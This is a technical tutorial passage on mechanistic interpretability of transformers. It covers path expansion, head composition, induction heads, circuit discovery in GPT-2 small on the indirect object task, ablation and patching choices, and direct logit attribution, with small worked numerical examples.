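# Reverse-engineering transformer circuits by pruning the computational graph and tracing paths to the logits

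## The transformer as a graph and as a sum of paths

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers try to recover the steps from a network's weights and internal values, as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Much of the work on language models concerns circuits, which are small parts of a network that together account for one behaviour on a specified kind of input. To find a circuit, a researcher represents the network's computation as a graph, removes the parts that make little difference to the behaviour, and explains what passes along the remaining connections, through to the scores for possible next words.

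The usual worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the circuit for it contains about two dozen attention heads. GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, which makes exhaustive checks feasible, and papers from 2026 still use it as a test case.

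### From tokens to logits

A GPT-style model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix (W_E), then adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. In GPT-2 small, each of these vectors is 768 numbers long. From then on, every position carries a running vector of the same length. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

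Each layer changes the stream in two steps. First, the attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, work in parallel to carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get about four times as many numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. *Formulation*, the course notes of Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), describes the first matrix as a bank of pattern detectors and the second as containing what each detector adds to the stream when it fires.

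Heads and MLPs never overwrite the stream. They add to it. So the vector at position i, at any depth, is an exact sum:

```
x_i  =  token embedding  +  position vector  +  everything earlier heads and MLPs wrote at i
```

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix (W_U) maps the residual stream to logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then adding, the logits also split into one contribution per component.

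Each component reads the stream through LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean from each entry, divides by a measure of the entries' spread, and applies a learned linear map. The derivations below start without LayerNorm, MLPs, position vectors and bias terms, then add LayerNorm and the MLPs back after establishing the basic sum.

### A head as a pattern and a copying map

Textbooks describe an attention head with four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. At each position j the head computes a value vector W_V x_j. At position i it takes a weighted average of the values from all positions up to i, with weights A_ij, and multiplies the result by W_O before adding it to the stream. Written as one line, with W_OV standing for the product W_O W_V:

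```
head output at i  =  Σ_j  A_ij · W_OV x_j
```

The weights come from the other two matrices, W_Q and W_K. Position i supplies a query, W_Q x_i, position j supplies a key, W_K x_j, and their dot product is the attention score. The score can be written as x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. The usual scaling factor can be absorbed into W_QK. A softmax over the positions j then turns the scores into weights that add up to one.

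The head's four weight matrices act only in pairs. W_QK determines where the head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies from there and in what form. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They write the whole head as A ⊗ W_OV, where A mixes positions and W_OV acts on each position's vector separately. Both products are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 small, but each has rank 64 at most, because the queries, keys and values inside a head have only 64 entries. A head therefore reads from and writes to small subspaces of the residual stream, and two heads can easily use subspaces that hardly overlap.

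### One layer, expanded

Take a model with a single layer of heads and nothing else. Write t_i for the token at position i, as a vector with a single 1 in it, so that its embedding is W_E t_i. The stream after the layer is that embedding plus what each head h wrote. Multiplying through by W_U gives:

```
logits_i  =  W_U W_E t_i                               (direct path)
          +  Σ_h Σ_j  A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j      (one term per head)
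```

This is the path expansion. A product of layers has become a sum in which every term runs from input tokens to logits.

The direct path moves no information between positions, so it can represent at most statistics about which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each head term involves two tables with a row and a column for every vocabulary token. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score between any two tokens, and W_U W_OV W_E gives how attending to any token changes the output logits. Together they describe rules of the form "if A occurred earlier and the current token is B, raise the logit of C". In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of 12 heads appeared to be mainly copying heads, which raise the logit of whatever token they attend to.

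The split into two tables also predicts mistakes. Suppose a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The source token "keep" determines which outputs the head raises, and the current token affects only how strongly, so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors. Still, a table for one head has around 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database.

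### Two layers and three kinds of composition

With a second layer, heads can build on one another. Let e_j be the embedding at position j and u_j the total that first-layer heads wrote there. A second-layer head reads e_j + u_j, and because W_OV is linear, what it copies splits into a part from e_j and a part from u_j. Substituting gives:

```
logits_i  =  W_U W_E t_i                                                (direct path)
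          +  Σ_h Σ_j  A^h_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_E t_j                       (each head alone, both layers)
          +  Σ_g Σ_h Σ_j  (A^h A^g)_ij · W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E t_j      (g in layer 1, then h in layer 2)
```

With 12 heads per layer, the sum has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. Each of the 144 terms that pair a head from each layer behaves like a single head, with attention pattern A^h A^g and copying matrix W_OV^h W_OV^g. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. This kind of connection is called value composition, or V-composition.

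First-layer heads can also change where a second-layer head attends. Its scores expand in the same way:

```
score_ij  =  (e_i + u_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + u_j)
          =  e_iᵀ W_QK e_j  +  u_iᵀ W_QK e_j  +  e_iᵀ W_QK u_j  +  u_iᵀ W_QK u_j
```

The first of the four terms involves only the embeddings. In the second, an earlier head has altered the query (Q-composition); in the third, the key (K-composition); and in the fourth, both. None of this appears as a separate term in the logit sum, because it is inside the weights A.

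Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, counts all the terms for two layers, treating each layer as a block. A second-layer head has three inputs, and each can come from the embedding or from layer one, which gives eight terms. The direct path and layer one alone bring the total to ten. Three of these terms involve no composition, three involve one, and four involve two or three. Taylor notes that this expansion is only approximate, because the softmax does not act on each term separately.

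The weights alone give a rough measure of how strongly an earlier head g can feed a later head h. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiply W_QK of h by W_OV of g, take the size of the product (the root of the sum of its squared entries), and divide by the sizes of the two matrices. For Q-composition they transpose W_QK first, and for V-composition they replace it with W_OV of h. The score lies between 0 and 1 and is high when g writes in the directions that h reads.

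### A worked example with four numbers per position

A model small enough to compute by hand shows how the components work together. Its vocabulary is A and B, and its input is a start marker followed by "A B A". The correct next token is B, because B followed the earlier A. The residual stream has four slots. The first two record the current token and the last two start at zero, so A is (1,0,0,0), B is (0,1,0,0), and the start marker is (0,0,0,0).

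Each layer has one head. The first head attends entirely to the previous position (the start marker attends to itself) and copies that position's slots one and two into the current position's slots three and four, so each position also stores the token before it. The second head compares slots one and two of the query with slots three and four of the key and gives a match a score of 3.3. It multiplies slots one and two of whatever it attends to by 5 and copies the result into the same slots. The unembedding reads slots one and two.

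| Position | Embedding | After the first head | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0,0,0) | (0,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.033 |
| A | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) | 0 | 0.033 |
| B | (0,1,0,0) | (0,1,1,0) | 3.3 | 0.900 |
| A | (1,0,0,0) | (1,0,0,1) | 0 | 0.033 |

With those weights in hand, the logits at the final position are a plain sum over four paths.

| Path | Logit of A | Logit of B |
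|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| First head alone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Second head alone | 0.33 | 4.50 |
| First head, then second, through values | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.33 | 4.50 |

B's logit is 3.17 higher than A's. This is the logit difference, the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong token.

Both rows that contain the first head are zero because it affects the logits only through the second head's keys. Deleting it leaves slots three and four empty and every score at 0, so the second head spreads its attention evenly at 0.25 per position. The logits become 3.50 for A and 1.25 for B, so the model wrongly favors A by 2.25.

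The pair is the simplest form of an induction head. A previous-token head labels each position with the token before it, and a later head attends to a position whose label matches the current token and copies the token there. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in a trained two-layer model, where it also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, for which stored statistics about language are no help. They first reported that K-composition with a single previous-token head was the only substantial composition in the model, but co-author Chris Olah later traced the diagram behind this claim to a software bug. The corrected diagram still shows the previous-token connection, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

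The same wiring appears in GPT-2 small. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed 28,512 composition scores, one for each of the three kinds of composition between every pair of heads in different layers. After comparing each score with others of the same kind and layer distance, Wang kept 1,051 as exceptional. Although the calculation used no text, head 4.11 (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), which attends to the previous token, ranked first among the K-composition sources for each of the five induction heads.

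Wang then grouped the heads by these connections and froze the outputs of the 30-head group that contained the induction heads. This removed 94.7% of the model's advantage on repeated random text. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, and freezing random groups of the same make-up removed a median of 1.9%. So the five heads that fit the textbook description are only part of the mechanism. The freezing test matters because high scores show which channels the weights allow, but not whether the model uses them on a given prompt.

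### Where the sum is exact

In the example, the path table came after the attention weights, and this order matters in general. Elhage and colleagues describe it as running the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. With the patterns frozen, an attention-only model without LayerNorm is a linear function of its input tokens, and the path expansion of the logits holds exactly.

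When the attention patterns are no longer frozen, attention scores still add up term by term, but attention weights do not, because of the softmax. In the toy model, raising the matching score from 0 to 3.3 raises the weight on B from 0.25 to 0.90, and adding another 3.3 raises it only to 0.996. Neither half of the score accounts for a fixed share of the attention, so the effect of a path through a query or key depends on the other terms in the sum.

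LayerNorm is the milder problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) gives the general condition: the stream is linear only if nothing nonlinear acts on it between a write and a read. Most of LayerNorm meets it. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, and so is the learned scaling, which means that both can merge into the neighbouring weight matrices. Only the division by the spread depends on the input, and it multiplies every term in the stream by the same number. Record that number on a given prompt, hold it fixed, and the sum is exact again for that prompt. Elhage and colleagues point out a cost: paths that pass through different LayerNorms undergo different rescalings, so their sizes are hard to compare. (Retraining a model without LayerNorm avoids the issue.)

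MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, are harder to split into paths because their nonlinear function applies to the sum of everything in the stream. Suppose, for simplicity, that the function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the embedding contributes 3 to a neuron and a head contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1. Applying the function to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3 instead. There is no obvious way to divide the true output of 1 between the embedding and the head.

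*Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network of L blocks would expand exactly into 2^L paths if every block were linear. For real blocks, the paper uses a generalisation of Taylor series to write the network as a sum of paths plus a remainder, which generally does not vanish but is sometimes small in practice. The last MLP in a model is a partial exception, since its neurons affect the logits linearly once their activations are known.

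The graph still describes a full transformer. Each component receives every earlier output as a separate input, adds these inputs together, and computes something from the total. A researcher can replace any one of the inputs and rerun the model. However, a path no longer contributes a fixed amount to the logits, so researchers measure its effect by changing what travels along it, a technique called path patching.

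### Thirty-two thousand edges, 10^17 paths

A transformer can be drawn as a graph with a node for each attention head, each MLP, the embedded input and the output logits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this as the common choice, but notes that nodes can also be finer, such as single neurons or the learned directions known as sparse features. An edge runs from one node to another if the second reads what the first wrote. Because the residual stream keeps every component's output, edges can skip layers. According to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), each head in GPT-2 small receives an edge from every component in earlier layers, each MLP receives edges from the same components and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from every component.

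*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts the graph's edges. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, so each source connects to it by three edges. That gives 28,512 edges between heads, 3,744 between a head and either the input or an MLP, 78 among the input and the MLPs, and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491.

The number of edges depends on how one draws the graph. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position, so GPT-2 small's graph has about 590,000 edges on IOI prompts. The graph for Meta's larger Llama-3-8B, drawn the same way, has more than 25 million.

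A path is a chain of edges from the input to the logits. In each layer, it can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. This gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26^12, or about 10^17, paths over twelve layers. This count treats a head's three inputs as one. Counting them separately, as in the total of 32,491 edges, gives 37 × 2 = 74 choices per layer and about 3 × 10^22 paths. At a thousand tests per second, testing every edge once would take about half a minute, while testing even the 10^17 paths would take about three million years.

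Most of these paths are long, and some evidence suggests that long ones matter less. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas derived the path sum for attention in *Attention is not all you need* (2021), before Elhage and colleagues, who credit them for it. They count the paths through exactly k heads, in a model with L layers of H heads each, as the number of ways to choose k of the L layers, times H^k. Counting only attention heads, GPT-2 small has 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three, out of a total of 13^12, or about 2 × 10^13. Roughly three quarters of the total pass through eleven or twelve heads.

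Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls, then tested them using only random samples of paths of the same length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on convex hulls, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

Elhage and colleagues reached a similar result on their two-layer model without listing any paths. They recorded the attention patterns, then ran the model with those patterns fixed, saving each head's output but not adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path contributed. In the next run they added the saved outputs to the stream, which included paths through one head. Each further run used the outputs saved from the previous one and so included paths through one more head. The drop in prediction error from one run to the next measures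 how much paths of the added length contribute. Virtual heads contributed little, and second-layer heads acting alone contributed most.

Both experiments used small models and followed paths through values only. In either, an induction head would count as a path of length one, because the previous-token head contributes through the induction head's attention pattern. The results give some reason to expect that few value paths matter, but they don't show how many steps it takes to compute the attention patterns.

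A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for one behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) defines it as a subset of the edges, or equivalently as an on-off switch for each edge. GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 candidate circuits, far too many to try them all. But its 32,491 edges are few enough to score one by one, and removing edges quickly reduces the number of paths because the choices at each layer multiply. Suppose pruning leaves three successive groups of three heads, with one input branch per head. A path can go through one of the three heads in each group or skip the group, so at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 paths remain, including the direct one, which is few enough for a person to read.

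This is why researchers prune first and list paths afterwards. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) turns trained transformers into programs in a small formal language. It depends on this order because pruning by causal tests keeps the programs short even though the number of possible paths is exponential. The method did not work on some of the models, possibly because their mechanisms really are complicated.

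## Choosing the behaviour, the comparison inputs and the graph

Pruning a graph shows which parts of a model matter for a particular score on particular prompts, when researchers replace those parts' normal outputs with chosen values. Changing any of these can change the circuit, so researchers choose the score, prompts and replacement values before pruning.

### The indirect object task

An IOI prompt has an opening clause with two names and a main clause in which one person gives something to the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* labels the repeated name S, for subject, and its two occurrences S1 and S2. The model should end the sentence with the other name, labelled IO for indirect object.

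The prompts come from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". Each template has two versions, one that repeats the first name ("Mary and John … Mary gave") and one that repeats the second ("Mary and John … John gave"). The slots are filled at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Every word on these lists is one token long, so prompts from the same template line up token by token.

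Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gives IO a higher logit than S 99.3% of the time, and the mean logit difference is 3.56. A difference of that size makes IO about 35 times as probable as S. The mean probability of IO is only 49%, though, because many words other than the two names could come next.

The researchers pair each prompt with a counterfactual input, a matched prompt that lacks the information under study. The counterfactual keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no single right answer, but a name is still a likely next word. A head that only signals that a name comes next should therefore output much the same thing on both prompts, so swapping one output for the other will not reveal that head.

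Other matched prompts isolate other information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several for a prompt whose names run "John and Mary … John":

| Names in the matched prompt | What the comparison can trace |
|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
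| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Signals that depend on a name being repeated |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the relevant components |

The choice of comparison input affects which heads a search finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda looked for the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. Most of their tests found at most one of the three when they replaced S2 with the other name, but almost every test found all three when they changed S1 and IO instead.

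*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) treats the dataset as part of the definition of a behaviour, since an explanation that holds on one set of prompts may fail on another. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, inserting a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day", raises GPT-2 small's error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting one that mentions the subject again lowers it to 0.4%. A circuit found on the original prompts may not explain either result.

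Even the choice of vocabulary can change which circuit a search finds. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models (open models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) a simple copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. An automated search produced 75 circuits, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Finding two different circuits is therefore only weak evidence that a model uses two mechanisms.

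### What each metric hides

Logit difference suits IOI because, LayerNorm aside, each component contributes to it additively. A head that raises all names equally contributes nothing. The metric's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish a rise in IO's logit from a fall in S's. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if a corrupted prompt makes the model confident of the wrong name, anything that flattens its output will improve the difference, even if it only damages the model. They advise checking the two logits separately.

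Probabilities are easier to read, but effects on them aren't additive. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, or from 0.1% to 0.7%, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer.

GPT-2 small has two heads that hurt its performance on IOI, 10.7 and 11.10. Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, restored one head's original output at a time, and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. After the corruption, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to meet the cutoff of 0.027, but both heads met the cutoff for logit difference. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the probability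 started at 0.0005, and neither head met the cutoff for probability.

Accuracy hides still more, because a component registers only if it tips the model from one answer to another.

KL divergence compares the full and edited models' entire output distributions. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the vocabulary, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the edited model's, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. It detects both harmful and helpful heads, but it also counts changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a".

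Cross-entropy loss, the negative log of the probability given to the correct next token, doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread over wrong tokens. Li and Janson point out that some components may make a model slightly worse on the chosen prompts but better on other text. A search for the lowest loss could discard these components, even though the model uses them, and produce a circuit with lower loss than the full model. KL divergence from the full model doesn't reward a circuit for outperforming the model in this way.

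The order of averaging also affects the measured error. Suppose a circuit's logit difference is 2 higher than the full model's on half the prompts and 2 lower on the rest. Averaging the logit differences before comparing them gives an error of zero. Comparing them prompt by prompt and then averaging the sizes of the errors gives 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the IOI circuit's faithfulness score (how closely the circuit alone matches the model) averages first, so it could hide such errors.

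Cancellation can also be useful. If prompts ask which of two animals is bigger, the model may partly favour the animal with the more common name. Adding the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels that preference on average and leaves the parts that deal with size.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation means replacing a component's output to remove the information it carries. The simplest replacement is zero, but this could also break later components. If a head outputs nearly the same vector on every prompt, that vector carries no information about the names, yet later components may depend on it as a constant offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps for this reason.

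Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This keeps the offset, but it also keeps any information that is constant across those prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the signal that a name was repeated. The researchers therefore averaged over the three-name prompts, one template at a time, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

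The mean may also be a value that the head never outputs. If a head outputs +1 when the first name is repeated and −1 when the second is, its mean output is 0, and training may never have shaped how later layers respond to 0. According to Li and Janson, the mean is the best constant replacement if the later computation is linear and error is measured as squared distance, but otherwise it can be arbitrarily bad.

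Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random. The new value is realistic, but it can carry false information. Suppose a model uses one component to tell two possible inputs apart and is always certain of the right label. Without that information, it could do no better than giving each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. With the component's value from the other input, it is certain of the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. Li and Janson call the removal of information deletion and the insertion of false information spoofing, and argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

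Their remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to normal. They start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent to minimise KL divergence from the full model. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead minimises the language-modelling loss on the task's data, for up to 1,000 steps.

By definition, no replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. For the median head or MLP on IOI, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. This suggests that most of the damage in the older methods came from the replacement value, not from the missing information. However, a well-chosen constant might activate a normally unused mechanism and make an important component look dispensable. Li and Janson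 think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms for a complex task.

Researchers can also replace a component's value with its value on the matched three-name prompt. That prompt has the same template, place and object as the original, so the replacement removes only the information the researcher chose to vary. Among the other methods Li and Janson compared, optimal ablation ranked components most similarly to this method, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

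An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows how much that choice matters. They gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100, which the model completes with another number 88.1% of the time. They replaced each head's output with its output on an altered prompt, made either by adding random noise to the input or by swapping N for a different number.

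| Heads replaced | Chance of a number, noisy input | Chance of a number, different number |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All heads | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The researchers speculate that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise destroys that information, while swapping in another number preserves it. Swapping the number in all heads still had a large effect on the output (a KL divergence of 3.1), but it changed which numbers the model favoured, not whether it predicted a number. Someone studying how the model recognises a number would want these two heads in the circuit, unlike someone studying how it uses N's value.

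Noise can also disrupt a mechanism instead of redirecting it. On normal IOI prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers give IO an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on S2, the name movers split their attention between IO (0.26) and S1 (0.21). Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered only 49% of the logit difference lost to noise, but all of the difference lost when the corruption was a swapped name.

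*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) repeats the common argument that replacement values should come from real prompts because zeros and means push the model too far from states it could reach. Li and Janson reply that nearly any internal replacement does this. Other neurons usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so changing one alone creates a combination the model would not produce. They care more about whether the new value misleads later components.

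### Adding corruption or restoring clean values

Activation patching copies a component's value from one run of the model into another, and it can go in either direction. Noising puts a value from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda show that these are not mirror images, using a component C that depends on A and B:

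| Circuit | Noise A or B alone | Restore A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C fails, so the test finds both | C stays off, so the test finds neither |
| C needs either A or B | C still works, so the test finds neither | C recovers, so the test finds both |

Both structures can occur in transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head resembles the AND case, and a head with a backup resembles the OR case.

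In their made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising finds both word embeddings, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the computation before it. If restoring a component's clean value recovers the behaviour, this therefore shows that the information passes through that component, but not how it got there.

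*Interpretability in the Wild* uses noising, which replaces activations from the original prompts with values from the three-name prompts. Zhang and Nanda instead restored clean values one head at a time, and they describe the set of IOI heads they found as far from complete. They also corrupted the prompts differently, so the direction of patching is only one possible reason for the missing heads.

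### How finely to draw the graph

The same forward pass can be represented by many equally correct graphs. Splitting a head's input into query, key and value shows which of these an earlier component affects. In the four-slot example above, a graph with a single edge between the two heads would show that they are connected, but not that the first affects only the second's keys.

Researchers also choose which components not to ablate. The IOI study never ablated MLPs while searching for the circuit. Removing any one MLP after the first left the model performing well, but removing all of them together destroyed its performance. The 26 heads in the circuit therefore need working MLPs to do the task.

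Another choice is whether to give each head a separate node at every token position. The IOI study does, and its circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. Many automated methods instead give each head a single node and add up its scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* shows two problems with this. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero, and an edge with a small effect at every position can outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

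To measure the cancellation, the researchers ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI twice, once letting positive and negative scores offset each other across positions and once summing their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. Repeating the same ranking on different subsets of prompts changed it by only 3.9%.

A position-aware graph has separate edges between positions, so a head at position t has one query, plus a key and a value from every position up to t. On a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, circuits found in this graph matched the model about as well as position-blind circuits did, while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

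Prompts of different lengths complicate this, because the fifth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. The researchers solve this problem with a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" that groups matching tokens, so that "war" and "Black Plague" count as the same position. A language model can write the schema, but circuits are less accurate when the spans are poorly divided. One automatic schema put all four digits of a year into a single span, and small circuits built on it did worse than those that split the year into its first and last two digits. The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so a schema with separate labels for IO and S1 could not cover both name orders in the IOI data.

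Individual neurons give an even finer graph. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of them in its MLPs, compared with 144 attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse components, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and dividing them further only where there is an effect.

The circuit has to be tested at the level of detail used to select it. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only the selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

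### Choices to record before starting

The IOI study's settings show what to write down:

| Choice | Setting in the IOI study |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 templates, two name orders, one-token names |
| Counterfactual inputs | Same template, three unrelated names |
| Metric | Logit of IO minus logit of S |
| Averaging | Over prompts first, then compare circuit with model |
| Replacement value | Template mean for ablations, a single matched prompt for path patching |
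| Direction | Corrupted values into clean runs |
| Nodes | Attention heads at each token position |
| Left intact | MLPs, LayerNorm and embeddings |

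## Finding the components that write directly to the logits

Researchers usually trace a circuit backwards from the output because each logit has a known meaning, unlike most internal activations. They start with the components that write to the logits directly, rather than through later components.

### Splitting the logit difference

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row per vocabulary token, called the token's unembedding vector. A token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the final residual stream, after the last LayerNorm. So the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is the dot product of the normalised stream with a single vector, u_Mary − u_John. Because the stream is a sum of component outputs, each component contributes a separate amount:

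```
contribution of c  =  [ γ ⊙ (c − mean of c) / σ ]  ·  ( u_Mary − u_John )
```

Here c is the component's output at the last position, σ is the standard deviation of the full residual stream's entries there, and γ holds LayerNorm's learned scaling factors, one per entry. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. The contributions of all the heads, MLPs and embeddings, plus a constant from the bias terms, add up to the logit difference.

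Suppose a stream with four entries ends at (2, 2, −2, −2), which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 2. Every γ is 1 and there are no biases. Mary's unembedding vector is (1, 0, −1, 0) and John's is (−1, 0, 0, 0), so Mary's minus John's is (2, 0, −1, 0).

| Component | Output | Dot product with (2, 0, −1, 0) | Contribution (divided by 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0.0 |
| Head A | (3, 0, −2, −1) | 8 | 4.0 |
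| Head B | (−1, 0, 1, 0) | −3 | −1.5 |
| MLP | (0, 1, −1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 6 | 3.0 |

The bias constant can matter in a real model. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, reports that GPT-2 small's final LayerNorm bias raises John's logit by 1 relative to Mary's. Using two versions of each prompt, with the names swapped, cancels this effect.

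Head A supplies 133% of the total in the table because head B's contribution is negative. It supplies 89% of the positive contributions alone. The choice of denominator matters far more when a model has many small components. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and split its logits among 46,080 neurons and attention channels (single entries of a head's value vector). At the median, contributions against the predicted token were twenty times the net, so a net of 10 would combine roughly +210 and −200. Reaching 90% of the net took a median of 53 components, while reaching 90% of the positive total took 11,974.

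### The logit lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the same unembedding step to the whole stream partway through the model. It applies the final normalisation and W_U to the stream after a chosen layer, then ranks the tokens by score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a twelve-layer model reading "A B C A B", where "C" might enter the top 20 at layer 6 and rise to first place by the end. With σ fixed, the change in the lens's logit difference across a layer equals the sum of the direct contributions of that layer's heads and MLP.

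The logit lens assumes that the middle of the model represents tokens in the same directions as the end, which is not always true. For one passage, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and produced readable predictions in earlier layers. Oskin objects that a learned correction is a second model, which researchers also have to understand.

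*PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highly at layer 10, and that information the model later uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Swapping the names in one head

Direct attribution counts everything a head writes towards "Mary", including what it would have written regardless of the names. Suppose head A writes (1, 0, 0, −1) on the matched prompt with three unrelated names. With σ still at 2, this contributes 1, so only 3 of the head's original 4 points depend on the names, and path patching measures those 3.

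*Interpretability in the Wild* patches each head's route to the logits as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on its three-name counterpart, and record every head's output.
2. Run the IOI prompt again. At the last position, give one head its output from the three-name prompt, and hold all the other heads at their IOI outputs. Let the MLPs and LayerNorms recompute.
3. Record the change in the logit difference, and average it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

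The later heads stay fixed, so they can't pass the change on. Later MLPs still can, which means the "direct" effects in this study include routes through MLPs.

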